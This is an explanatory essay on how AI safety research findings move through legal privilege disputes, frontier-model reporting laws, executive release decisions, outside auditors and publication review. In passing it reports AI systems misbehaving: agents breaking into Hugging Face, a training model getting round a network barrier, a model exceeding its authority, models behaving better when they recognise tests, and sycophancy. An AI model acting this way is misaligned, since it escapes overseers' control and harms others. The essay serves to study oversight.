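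European data-protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about an Austrian refused a mobile phone contract costing about ten euros a month. The person must get an understandable account of how the system used their data, and a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

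Both laws require a company to explain an individual decision truthfully and in terms an ordinary person can follow, but they don't require it to understand everything that happens inside its model. Researchers have to check that the explanation is true, because a lawyer can't tell from the wording.

### How a finding ends up in court

Suppose a woman turned down for a job sues the company that sells the reference-writing assistant. Her lawyers can ask for the researcher's report on missing achievements during discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand relevant evidence from the other. They can also ask for the drafts, the spreadsheet and the chat in which a colleague wrote "this is really bad". Once the company expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting material that might be relevant.

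Attorney-client privilege allows the company to withhold some of this. It protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to obtain legal advice. The client is the company, so a researcher's message to the company's lawyer can qualify, but only the company can decide to give up the protection. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material that lawyers or their helpers prepare for expected litigation.

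Confidentiality is one reason a lawyer may direct a study. If the lawyer has to advise whether a company's AI assistant breaks discrimination law, they can ask a researcher to test it, send the results only to them, and keep the analysis confidential. The company may then be more willing to look for faults, because it is not immediately creating evidence for its opponents. But if the lawyer restricts the report too tightly, the engineers who could fix the assistant may never see it.

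Privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The woman's lawyers can't ask what the researcher told the company's lawyer, but they can ask how often the assistant left out women's achievements. An ordinary research report doesn't become privileged just because somebody later sends it to a lawyer. David Levine, a law professor quoted in the Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026), says that calling a conversation privileged does not make it so, and that a court may have to decide.

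A company can also lose the protection if it discloses the advice to outsiders or uses the lawyer to help it commit a crime or fraud. Business advice may not be privileged, even when it comes from a lawyer.

American lending law also lets a lender keep the results of a "self-test" privileged if it corrects the likely violations it finds. The test has to create new information, for example by sending in people who pose as borrowers. An analysis of existing loan files does not count, so the privilege does not cover most of the fairness tests a researcher would run on a credit model.

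### Meta's research on young users

The most detailed public dispute about lawyers and company research involves Meta. It concerns social media and virtual reality more than AI models, and the researchers who complained mostly studied how people experienced the products. But lawyers could control tests of a chatbot in the same ways.

In 2025, six current and former Meta researchers gave Congress sworn statements and thousands of pages of documents. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified on 9 September at a hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026). They said Meta had tightened its control of research after 2021, when Frances Haugen, another employee, disclosed internal findings about Instagram's effects on teenagers.

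Savage had led research on children's safety in virtual reality. She said Meta assigned her a lawyer who told her what she could study and made sure her reports would not create a risk for the company if they became public. She could not tell the senators what percentage of children were being harmed, because Meta had not let her find out.

Sattizahn said that his team's research in Germany had found children receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and that Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. In his written answers, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025), he said that lawyers rejected some studies as too "risky", told researchers not to analyse data in certain ways, and decided who inside the company could read a report. He said they also edited the results in nearly every report he published after Haugen's disclosures.

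Meta denied the allegations and, according to the news site MyJoyOnline, called the central claims "nonsense". As quoted in the senators' questions and Sattizahn's answers, the company said that:

- its lawyers never edited results;
- it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13;
- it had approved almost 180 studies of safety and well-being in virtual reality since 2022;
- privacy law required it to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

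Sattizahn replied that the researchers had never alleged a blanket ban and had done many of the 180 studies themselves. The number of studies proves little, because Meta could have approved all 180 and still removed the most awkward questions from them.

On privacy law, Sattizahn said that his team had not interviewed the child, had collected nothing that could identify the child, and had the mother's consent to discuss what happened. If so, Meta's explanation does not fit this case well. But his reading of the law is too narrow, because European law protects anyone who can be identified, whatever their age, and a company that knows who the mother is may be able to work out who her child is. Even then, the law would not automatically have required deletion, since it often lets a company keep such data if it has a proper legal basis. Outsiders would need the interview records to say who was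 right, and Sattizahn says Meta erased the relevant part.

### What courts made of the lawyers' advice

Meta's files contain some evidence about similar advice. The District of Columbia sued the company in October 2023, alleging that it had violated consumer-protection law. Meta handed over four documents in which researchers discussed what lawyers had told them, then claimed privilege and demanded the documents back. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia rejected the privilege claim on 23 October 2025 in her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

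The documents dated from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits in California. In two, researchers passed on advice to remove passages showing that Meta knew teenagers were vulnerable because of their stage of development. The stated reason was that government investigators could use those passages. The third described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation for executives about harmful content that teenagers saw.

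A Meta executive had publicly denied that the company buried research it disliked, and the District argued that this gave up Meta's privilege on the subject. Williams disagreed, because the executive had not revealed any legal advice. But she found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers' advice to obscure its liability in the California lawsuits, which was enough to apply the exception to privilege for crime, fraud and similar misconduct.

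Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof, and Williams said she was not deciding whether Meta had committed misconduct. In *Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health* (2025), Meta told Bloomberg Law that the discussions with lawyers were routine and that it had not deleted or destroyed any research findings. *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs* (Curley, 2026) reports that Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026.

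Two California courts then examined the same four documents and reached the opposite conclusion. The federal court had sworn statements from the employees and found that the versions from before and after the advice still existed. According to *Meta didn't engage in evidence destruction in social media case* (Yuan, 2026), the court let Meta keep the advice confidential on condition that the company produce complete versions of the research documents. A state court in Los Angeles held that lawyers may give confidential advice on the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation.

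The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, two business groups, supported Meta's appeal against Williams's ruling. Their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that nearly all advice on reducing legal risk makes an opponent's case harder to prove. If giving such advice counted as misconduct, a company could hardly ask a lawyer anything in confidence. The groups represent companies that want strong privilege, but their argument is good. The California courts ask whether the original evidence survives, which also gives a lawyer a much clearer rule to follow than whether advice "obfuscates" something.

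The District's appeal court nevertheless left Williams's orders in place in July, though it did not quite endorse her reasoning. Meta had asked for an exceptional remedy, available only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" her conclusion (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

The federal judges in California did not fully agree with one another either. In May, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce the original version of a slide deck but kept lawyers' messages urging changes to it confidential, the Daily Journal reports in *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026). In August, Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had to decide whether Sattizahn could testify about lawyers' interference. She said she regarded a lawyer's comments on ongoing research as business advice, which privilege does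 not protect, but she protected one document that contained only legal opinion.

She also explained that if a lawyer gives a researcher privileged advice to change a report, and the company publishes the revised version, the researcher may still testify about what was in the original. But she doubted that Sattizahn's work on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook and Instagram.

A settlement ended the trial before its fifth day. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) puts the expected cost at about $12.2 billion over ten years, rising to $17.1 billion under certain conditions. Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Atkins's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (2026) reports that Gonzalez Rogers again raised concerns about Meta's handling of privilege at the hearing where she approved the deal.

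A researcher at another company can't tell from this which conversations with a lawyer will stay private. It is safer to assume that an opponent may eventually see every version of a report, whether or not the lawyer's comments on it stay private.

### Documents that frontier developers must produce

Meta's researchers mostly studied harms that no American law required the company to measure. Developers of the most capable AI models now have more specific duties. The table lists the main documents under California's SB 53, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and New York's RAISE Act.

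| Rules | Main documents | Time limit for a first incident report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public safety framework, a public report with each new model, and regular summaries for the state of catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU code, published in July 2025 | A safety framework and a model report for the EU's AI Office, and technical documentation for the Office and for companies that build on the model | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
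| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A public safety framework and model reports, much as in California | 72 hours |

Most of these duties apply only to the largest developers. California, for example, requires the framework from companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ calculations. The EU code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it must show another way that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

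Lawyers and managers can write the parts about who makes decisions, whom to contact and how the company handles copyright, but researchers have to supply the rest. They propose the level of ability at which a model becomes dangerous, design the tests, report the results and explain how far to trust them. They also supply the random samples of test inputs and outputs that the EU code calls for so that the AI Office can form its own view.

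SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own written framework, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. This gives researchers a strong argument when a manager wants to skip a test promised in the framework. It also gives lawyers a reason to promise less, because the state can enforce "we will run these four tests before every release" more easily than "we will conduct appropriate testing."

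Researchers also have to help decide what counts as an incident. In California, a company must report a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. To apply this rule to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, a lawyer would need to know whether they had deceived OpenAI or merely used a gap in its barriers, whether the test was designed to provoke deception, and what the attack implied about larger dangers. METR published its investigation 37 days after OpenAI discovered its agents' role, so a company with 15 days to report may have to do so before its researchers understand what happened.

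### Orders to keep users' conversations

A lawsuit can also change what privacy researchers can promise. In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and thought the conversations might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

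OpenAI objected that the order broke its commitments to users, who had no part in the dispute. The publishers also had a reasonable point, because nobody can recover deleted evidence. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November the court ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

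A court order to preserve conversations makes a deletion test incomplete. A researcher may confirm that a conversation is gone from a user's account and from the assistant's memory while a copy remains in a store kept for the court. Somebody then has to make sure that the copy stays out of training data and that few employees can open it. Removing identities from 20 million conversations also takes more than deleting names. A privacy researcher can help the lawyers by measuring how many people could still be identified and giving the judge the result.

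### Sharing safety results with competitors

Laboratories could learn a great deal from one another's tests and accidents, but competition law restricts what rivals may agree on and what business information they may exchange. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an investigation may deter companies from useful safety work, even where their fears about the law are wrong. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what they would allow, though this does not show that the law had stopped a particular project.

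The uncertainty grew in December 2024, when the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew joint guidelines, in place since 2000, in which they had recognised the benefits of some cooperation between competitors.

The legal risk depends heavily on what the companies share or agree to do. Two laboratories that exchange jailbreaks that work on models already on sale reveal little about prices or plans. A report on an accident with an unreleased model is riskier because it may disclose what the model can do and when it will be released, but a researcher can often remove those details without losing the lesson. An agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold is much riskier because competitors would be agreeing to hold back a product, which is the sort of thing competition law exists to prevent. Yet such an agreement might be the most valuable kind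 of cooperation in an emergency.

Some companies cooperate anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a pilot in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body with a voluntary arrangement for sharing safety information. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very few details of how this works. He wants Congress or regulators to define what is safe to share, using existing rules on joint research and information sharing as models. That would help researchers who want to cooperate, and make it harder for a company to blame competition law when it simply prefers to keep a result to itself.

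### The advantage of not knowing

Some legal caution improves research reports. The Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice point out that lawyers often warn employees against drawing legal conclusions or presenting one person's guess as the company's view. If a researcher writes that the reference assistant "illegally discriminates against women", a lawyer would be right to object. It would be more accurate, and more useful to an engineer, to write that the assistant "left out the achievement in 12 per cent of women's letters and 7 per cent of men's". Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury the company should keep its user research internal because he had seen a famous leak lead to misinterpretation. His fear has some basis, because a single sentence from a long report can look much worse in court than it did in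 context.

But the lawyer in this example changes only the wording, not the numbers. When a lawyer has the numbers removed, or stops the researcher from collecting them, the product team loses the evidence it needs to fix the fault. Researchers who expect this may also censor themselves or discuss a problem only in conversation, which leaves no record for people who join the team later.

The California courts' compromise deals with only part of this. If a company must hand over every version of a report, its opponents can see what somebody took out after a lawyer read it. But if a lawyer advises against the study and it never takes place, there are no versions to compare. Savage's missing percentage is a case of this second kind, and a rule about preserving documents would not have produced it.

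Legally requiring the test is a better remedy. A laboratory covered by SB 53 can't protect itself by choosing not to assess catastrophic risk, because it must publish a summary of its assessments. A researcher who needs another week of computing time can tell a manager that the law requires the result. But SB 53 doesn't help the women whose references omit their achievements, and reduced disparate-impact enforcement has made their case harder to press.

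The Meta settlement creates a duty of this sort. In WBUR's *D.C. attorney general on $17-billion settlement with Meta* (2026), the District of Columbia's attorney general discussed the deal, which won the District and the states that joined it changes to Facebook and Instagram as well as money. Meta must develop and test a model that identifies users under 13, remove the accounts it finds, and report the results every year. An independent auditor will check this work, so Meta's researchers will have to count at least some of the children whom, according to Savage, the company preferred not to know about.

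## How does a finding reach executives, and can it stop a release?

Most findings never reach an executive, because a product team can fix an ordinary fault itself. A finding goes higher when the product team won't make the fix, or when the company's safety framework requires somebody senior to decide.

### OpenAI's chain of decisions

Suppose a researcher at OpenAI suspects that a new model could help a novice make a known biological weapon. According to a company statement quoted by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, senior leads for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain, so the researcher would probably begin with one of these leads. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out what happens next:

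1. Researchers run automated tests, each with a score fixed in advance that signals possible danger. They put the results in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the report. It decides whether the model has reached a danger threshold, or asks for a slower "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or a review by outside experts.
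3. If the model has reached the threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways severe harm could happen, what would prevent each one, how well that works and how much risk remains.
4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. The chief executive, or somebody the chief executive has chosen, makes the decision.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and reverse the decision.

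The advisory group can't stop a release. Under the framework, the chief executive can decide without it, and the group has no power to "filibuster". The chief executive or their delegate appoints the members, for one year at a time, and the chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who keeps recommending delay could therefore lose their seat.

Only the board committee can overrule the chief executive, and to do that it has to know about the disagreement. The framework lets the committee ask for information but doesn't require the chief executive to report every rejected recommendation.

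OpenAI's framework offers some protection against a finding being lost or hidden. The company promises to record the group's decisions and reasons. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, and can report a suspected breach of the framework.

Very few findings qualify for this route. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in April 2025, the same month it released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A researcher who finds that a model is sycophantic, or that a recruitment tool ranks women below men, has to rely on ordinary launch reviews.

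A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers more risks. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It covers risks that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage in one incident, as well as manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI may not release the model until it has added safeguards to reduce it.

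OpenAI must also write down why it accepts the remaining risk, and which foreseeable changes would undermine that argument. This record could later give a researcher good reason to ask executives to reconsider, for example if the argument relies on a monitor to catch sabotage and a new test shows that the monitor misses it.

OpenAI has since added earlier checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before it goes to customers. The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so its involvement is less certain than in the 2025 procedure.

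### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to send their decision and the evidence to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can choose most of the directors. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, have to ask for this information. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now relies heavily on published Risk Reports, so outsiders can also examine the company's argument.

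The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a "safety case" for any model that reaches one of the framework's danger thresholds. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that the company has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Google can release the model only after a corporate governance body finds the argument adequate. An impatient executive may find a committee harder to override than an adviser, but it is also harder to tell who is responsible when a committee makes a mistake.

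In all three companies researchers supply evidence and insiders make the decision. Much therefore depends on what those insiders understand from a test result.

### What "no failures" means

A result may reach the chief executive as a single line on a slide, such as "no failures in 300 trials". Suppose the trials were questions about children's medicine, and the chatbot gave the right dose every time.

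If the chatbot's true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the 95 per cent upper bound, the researcher looks for the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The bound is therefore about 1 per cent. If the rate were any higher, the test would have found at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. Dividing three by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer.

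If parents ask a million such questions a day, a failure rate of 1 per cent means about 10,000 wrong doses. The true number may be far lower, but 300 trials are too few to tell. A chatbot that gave 1,000 wrong doses a day would pass this test about three times in four. The researcher would need about 300,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to ten wrong doses a day.

Even the 1 per cent bound depends on conditions that real tests often don't meet. If the 300 questions are ten questions, each worded 30 ways, the chatbot may get all 30 versions of a question right for the same reason. In the worst case the researcher has only ten independent trials, and the bound rises to 26 per cent. If the grader overlooks half of the wrong doses, the bound doubles to about 2 per cent. And if engineers repaired the chatbot using these same questions, a second run without errors is weak evidence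 of how it will answer other questions.

The test questions may also be easier than real ones. A worried parent may misspell the drug, forget to mention a second medicine, or raise the question after an hour of conversation about something else. The problem is worse with deliberate misuse, because attackers search for requests that work. Models such as Astra also often recognise tests and may behave better when they do, and more trials of the same kind would not rule this out.

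Tests for dangerous abilities have a similar weakness, because somebody may later find better tools or instructions for the model. Both of OpenAI's frameworks therefore treat a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it sometimes acts as if the model has. It did so with Astra on 7 August 2026, when it concluded from test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities.

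A chief executive could sensibly apply that rule more widely. A more honest slide about the chatbot would include the bound of 1 per cent, the fact that the test used short, clearly worded questions, and the time a larger test would take. The executive could then decide whether the extra certainty is worth the delay.

### The power to say no

A researcher may know all this and still have no way to stop a release. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues studied how companies divided responsibility for such decisions. They interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. The interviewees included engineers, lawyers and product managers whose work affected AI products, but nobody who did only research.

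Fourteen of the interviewees worked on their responsible-AI projects alone, and 11 did this work voluntarily on top of their official jobs. Interviewees commonly complained about a lack of accountability, saying that work went undone because nobody was sure who should do it. One interviewee's organisation got stuck on the question "Whose job is this?" when the interviewee raised new problems.

Companies mostly acted under outside pressure. Some interviewees raised questions in meetings such as "What if ProPublica [an American investigative news organisation] found out about ...?" One collected screenshots of an algorithm's bad results and sent them to influential colleagues. Several companies set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models close to release.

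Rakova and colleagues then took their early findings to a workshop at a machine-learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary company. One resulting recommendation was to give people at several levels of an organisation a veto. The evidence for this is thin, because the participants had chosen to attend and nobody tested the idea in a real company. But it addresses a weakness of the usual arrangement, in which only the chief executive has a veto. A warning then has to get past every manager below, and any of them may decide it isn't worth passing on.

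If each of 50 researchers could block a release for as long as they liked, the most cautious one would decide when it went ahead, and the company might never release anything. A temporary veto would be more practical. For example, a researcher could stop a release for three days, after which it would go ahead unless somebody more senior extended the delay and gave written reasons.

OpenAI already has a stronger rule for its own use of models. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when its monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They don't have to convince the chief executive first that the danger is real. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news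 report from November, OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

Releases work the other way round under the Preparedness Framework. Even the advisory group's recommendation against a release binds nobody.

### What happened when safety meant delay

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety-testing its new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were found only after two. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of tests that researchers already know how to run, but a new kind of fault often takes time to notice. If the schedule is short enough, researchers won't find such a fault before the release, so executives won't have to decide whether to act on it.

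Under the revised Preparedness Framework, published that same month, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the changes to the framework divided safety and security experts, some of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

OpenAI's conditions require it to confirm what the competitor has done, judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the competitor. The clause has some logic, because refusing to help an attacker achieves less if the attacker can get help from another company's model. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions, and if every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one would lower the standard for all the others.

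Anthropic made a larger concession to competition in February 2026. Its earlier policy had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, so a finding that they were inadequate was enough to require a pause. The new version dropped that promise, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This weakens safety researchers' position, because executives can now accept the finding and still carry on if a competitor is close behind, and researchers have no special authority on how close competitors are.

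Even when a company has promised in writing to stop, people can disagree about whether a model has reached the level that requires it. OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt development of a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the company's models appeared to have reached that level. OpenAI disagreed about its existing models, including Sol, which it had placed one level lower, but on 7 August it accepted that Astra might be Critical.

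It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, but some training and testing of Astra continued under the new security rules.

Whether this kept the promise depends on whether those rules met the standard for Critical safeguards, which the 2025 framework never defined. OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but 11 days after its finding about Astra it was still only promising to do so. Even at the lower level, the document leaves it very unclear how much assurance would be enough, a criticism made in the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Executives can more easily claim to have met a requirement when it isn't written down.

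### The release that OpenAI shelved

The clearest case of tests stopping a release came in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. In November OpenAI cited it as an example of a model it held back when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

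This is good evidence that alignment researchers can affect a major commercial decision. The framework has no danger threshold for a model that exceeds its authority, although such behaviour can count against its safeguards, so executives seem to have acted on more than a formal trigger. But the decision was easier than some. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only weeks earlier, so OpenAI was giving up an improvement to an existing product, and another failure would have been very damaging after the summer's incidents. Executives might have responded differently to a warning about the company's only new model in a quieter year.

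On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got round a network barrier and gained limited access to the internet. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI says such pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, because it doesn't know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, therefore proposed common standards. *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from InfoCom, describes their plan. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of ability. OpenAI would measure ability partly by how well a model predicts text, although its chief scientist concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare. The proposal leaves open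 who would enforce the limits.

Common standards would help researchers as well as companies. An executive who knows that competitors face the same test can't so easily reject a finding by pointing to what those competitors might do. But companies sometimes slow down without common standards. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, which the company said was unrelated to any safety incident.

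### Should safety staff report to the head of research?

In July 2026 OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told employees that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays the news from Wired and adds that Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. Stan counts this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

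The following month the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." Constantin points out that both sides agree senior staff now lead the work on separate subjects, so the dispute is partly about what counts as a team. Constantin's original article also argued that no single team still had a complete view. OpenAI answered that all the leads report to Jain. This gives one person an overview but doesn't show how many people still work on combining the evidence.

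Wired reported the merger on 10 July, the day before the Hugging Face attack began. The attack therefore did not prompt the merger, and the new arrangement had hardly had time to prevent the attack.

The case for integration is that safety researchers get involved earlier. When OpenAI added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's training, a safety researcher on the training team might have questioned the reward before the model learned to flatter people. OpenAI's changes since the Hugging Face attack also require safety researchers to work closely with training teams, because the company now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of training and asks for evidence of good behaviour throughout.

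A shared leader can also settle disputes over resources quickly. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. An executive in charge of both research and safety can decide to provide it.

But the same executive also has a reason to want safety work to use fewer resources, and the argument for independence is that nobody should assess their own work. If Glaese is responsible for research progress, she will have to weigh a safety team's request for another month against her own schedule. She may handle this conflict honestly, but outsiders have little way of knowing.

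Companies can get much of the benefit of both arrangements by separating the jobs. People who prevent and repair faults should work closely with those who train the model. Whoever decides whether a repair is good enough should have a different manager, a separate computing budget and the ability to report directly to the board. OpenAI's advisory group partly fills this second role, but it would do so better if the board appointed its members.

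### A resignation over safety culture

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, left the company later in 2026 after more than three years there. In an essay in The Atlantic, quoted by Mint, he accused OpenAI of racing from launch to launch without enough care. He argued that its approach begins with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise, and that safety now needs a humility that "isn't natural for people who have succeeded through their extreme confidence".

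Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from established safety professions. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports his comparison with nuclear engineering and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that a single fault or human error doesn't cause a disaster. He also wanted new science to make sure that more capable models behave safely when nobody is watching, ready before anyone builds them. He said he should have stayed to fight for this, but he thought changing the company's thinking was nearly impossible at the speed it was moving.

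OpenAI replied that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. It added that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down".

The events of 2026 support both accounts to some extent. OpenAI paused training several times and held back a model, at real cost. But of the two best-documented pauses, one came after its agents attacked another company and the other after a model got onto the internet, which is close to what Robinson means by fixing problems as they arise. The case of GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's account better, because the company acted on its own tests before the public could use the model.

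OpenAI shares some of his ambition. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. Ideally these would become safety cases like those in aviation or nuclear power, though OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous. If OpenAI applies this strictly, people who want to continue a training run will have to show that it is safe enough, and researchers who want to stop it will no longer have to prove that it is dangerous.

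California has made an accusation similar to Robinson's. In November its attorney general sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet.

### Auditors and board committees

On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. OpenAI already had such a committee. The auditor could matter more, because directors who hear about a model only from the chief executive are poorly placed to overrule that person.

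In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, and said the agreements would also help it meet its commitments under the accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

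Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but critics say they don't. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

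These limits matter because the first sign of trouble is often informal. Before the GPT-4o update, some testers felt that the model was slightly off. A remark like that is more likely to appear in a chat message than in a Capabilities Report, and an assessor who sees only finished documents will miss it.

The assessors advise and report, so the decision to release a model stays with OpenAI, but executives will find it harder to ignore them quietly. Apollo plans to put six people inside the company for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information from those reports, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

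## What may researchers publish or say outside the company?

University researchers can usually submit a paper to a journal without asking their employer, but company researchers need permission because their employment contracts normally make the results company property and forbid them to disclose confidential information. These contracts also limit what researchers can tell a journalist or a friend at another laboratory, though the law overrides these limits in some cases.

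### What publication review looks for

Suppose the researcher who tested the reference-writing assistant wants to publish her finding that it leaves out women's achievements more often than men's. Companies review publications differently, but several people may want to read her draft. Another scientist checks whether the test supports the claim. Someone who knows the company's plans looks for trade secrets and patentable inventions, since in many countries an inventor who publishes before applying for a patent loses the right to one. Security staff consider whether the paper could help an attacker, which is a minor concern here but would be a serious one if it explained a new jailbreak. A lawyer considers whether a rejected job applicant could quote it in court, and the communications department considers how the press might report it.

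These readers may approve the paper, ask for changes, delay it until a patent application is filed or a product launches, tell the authors to remove the company's name, or reject it.

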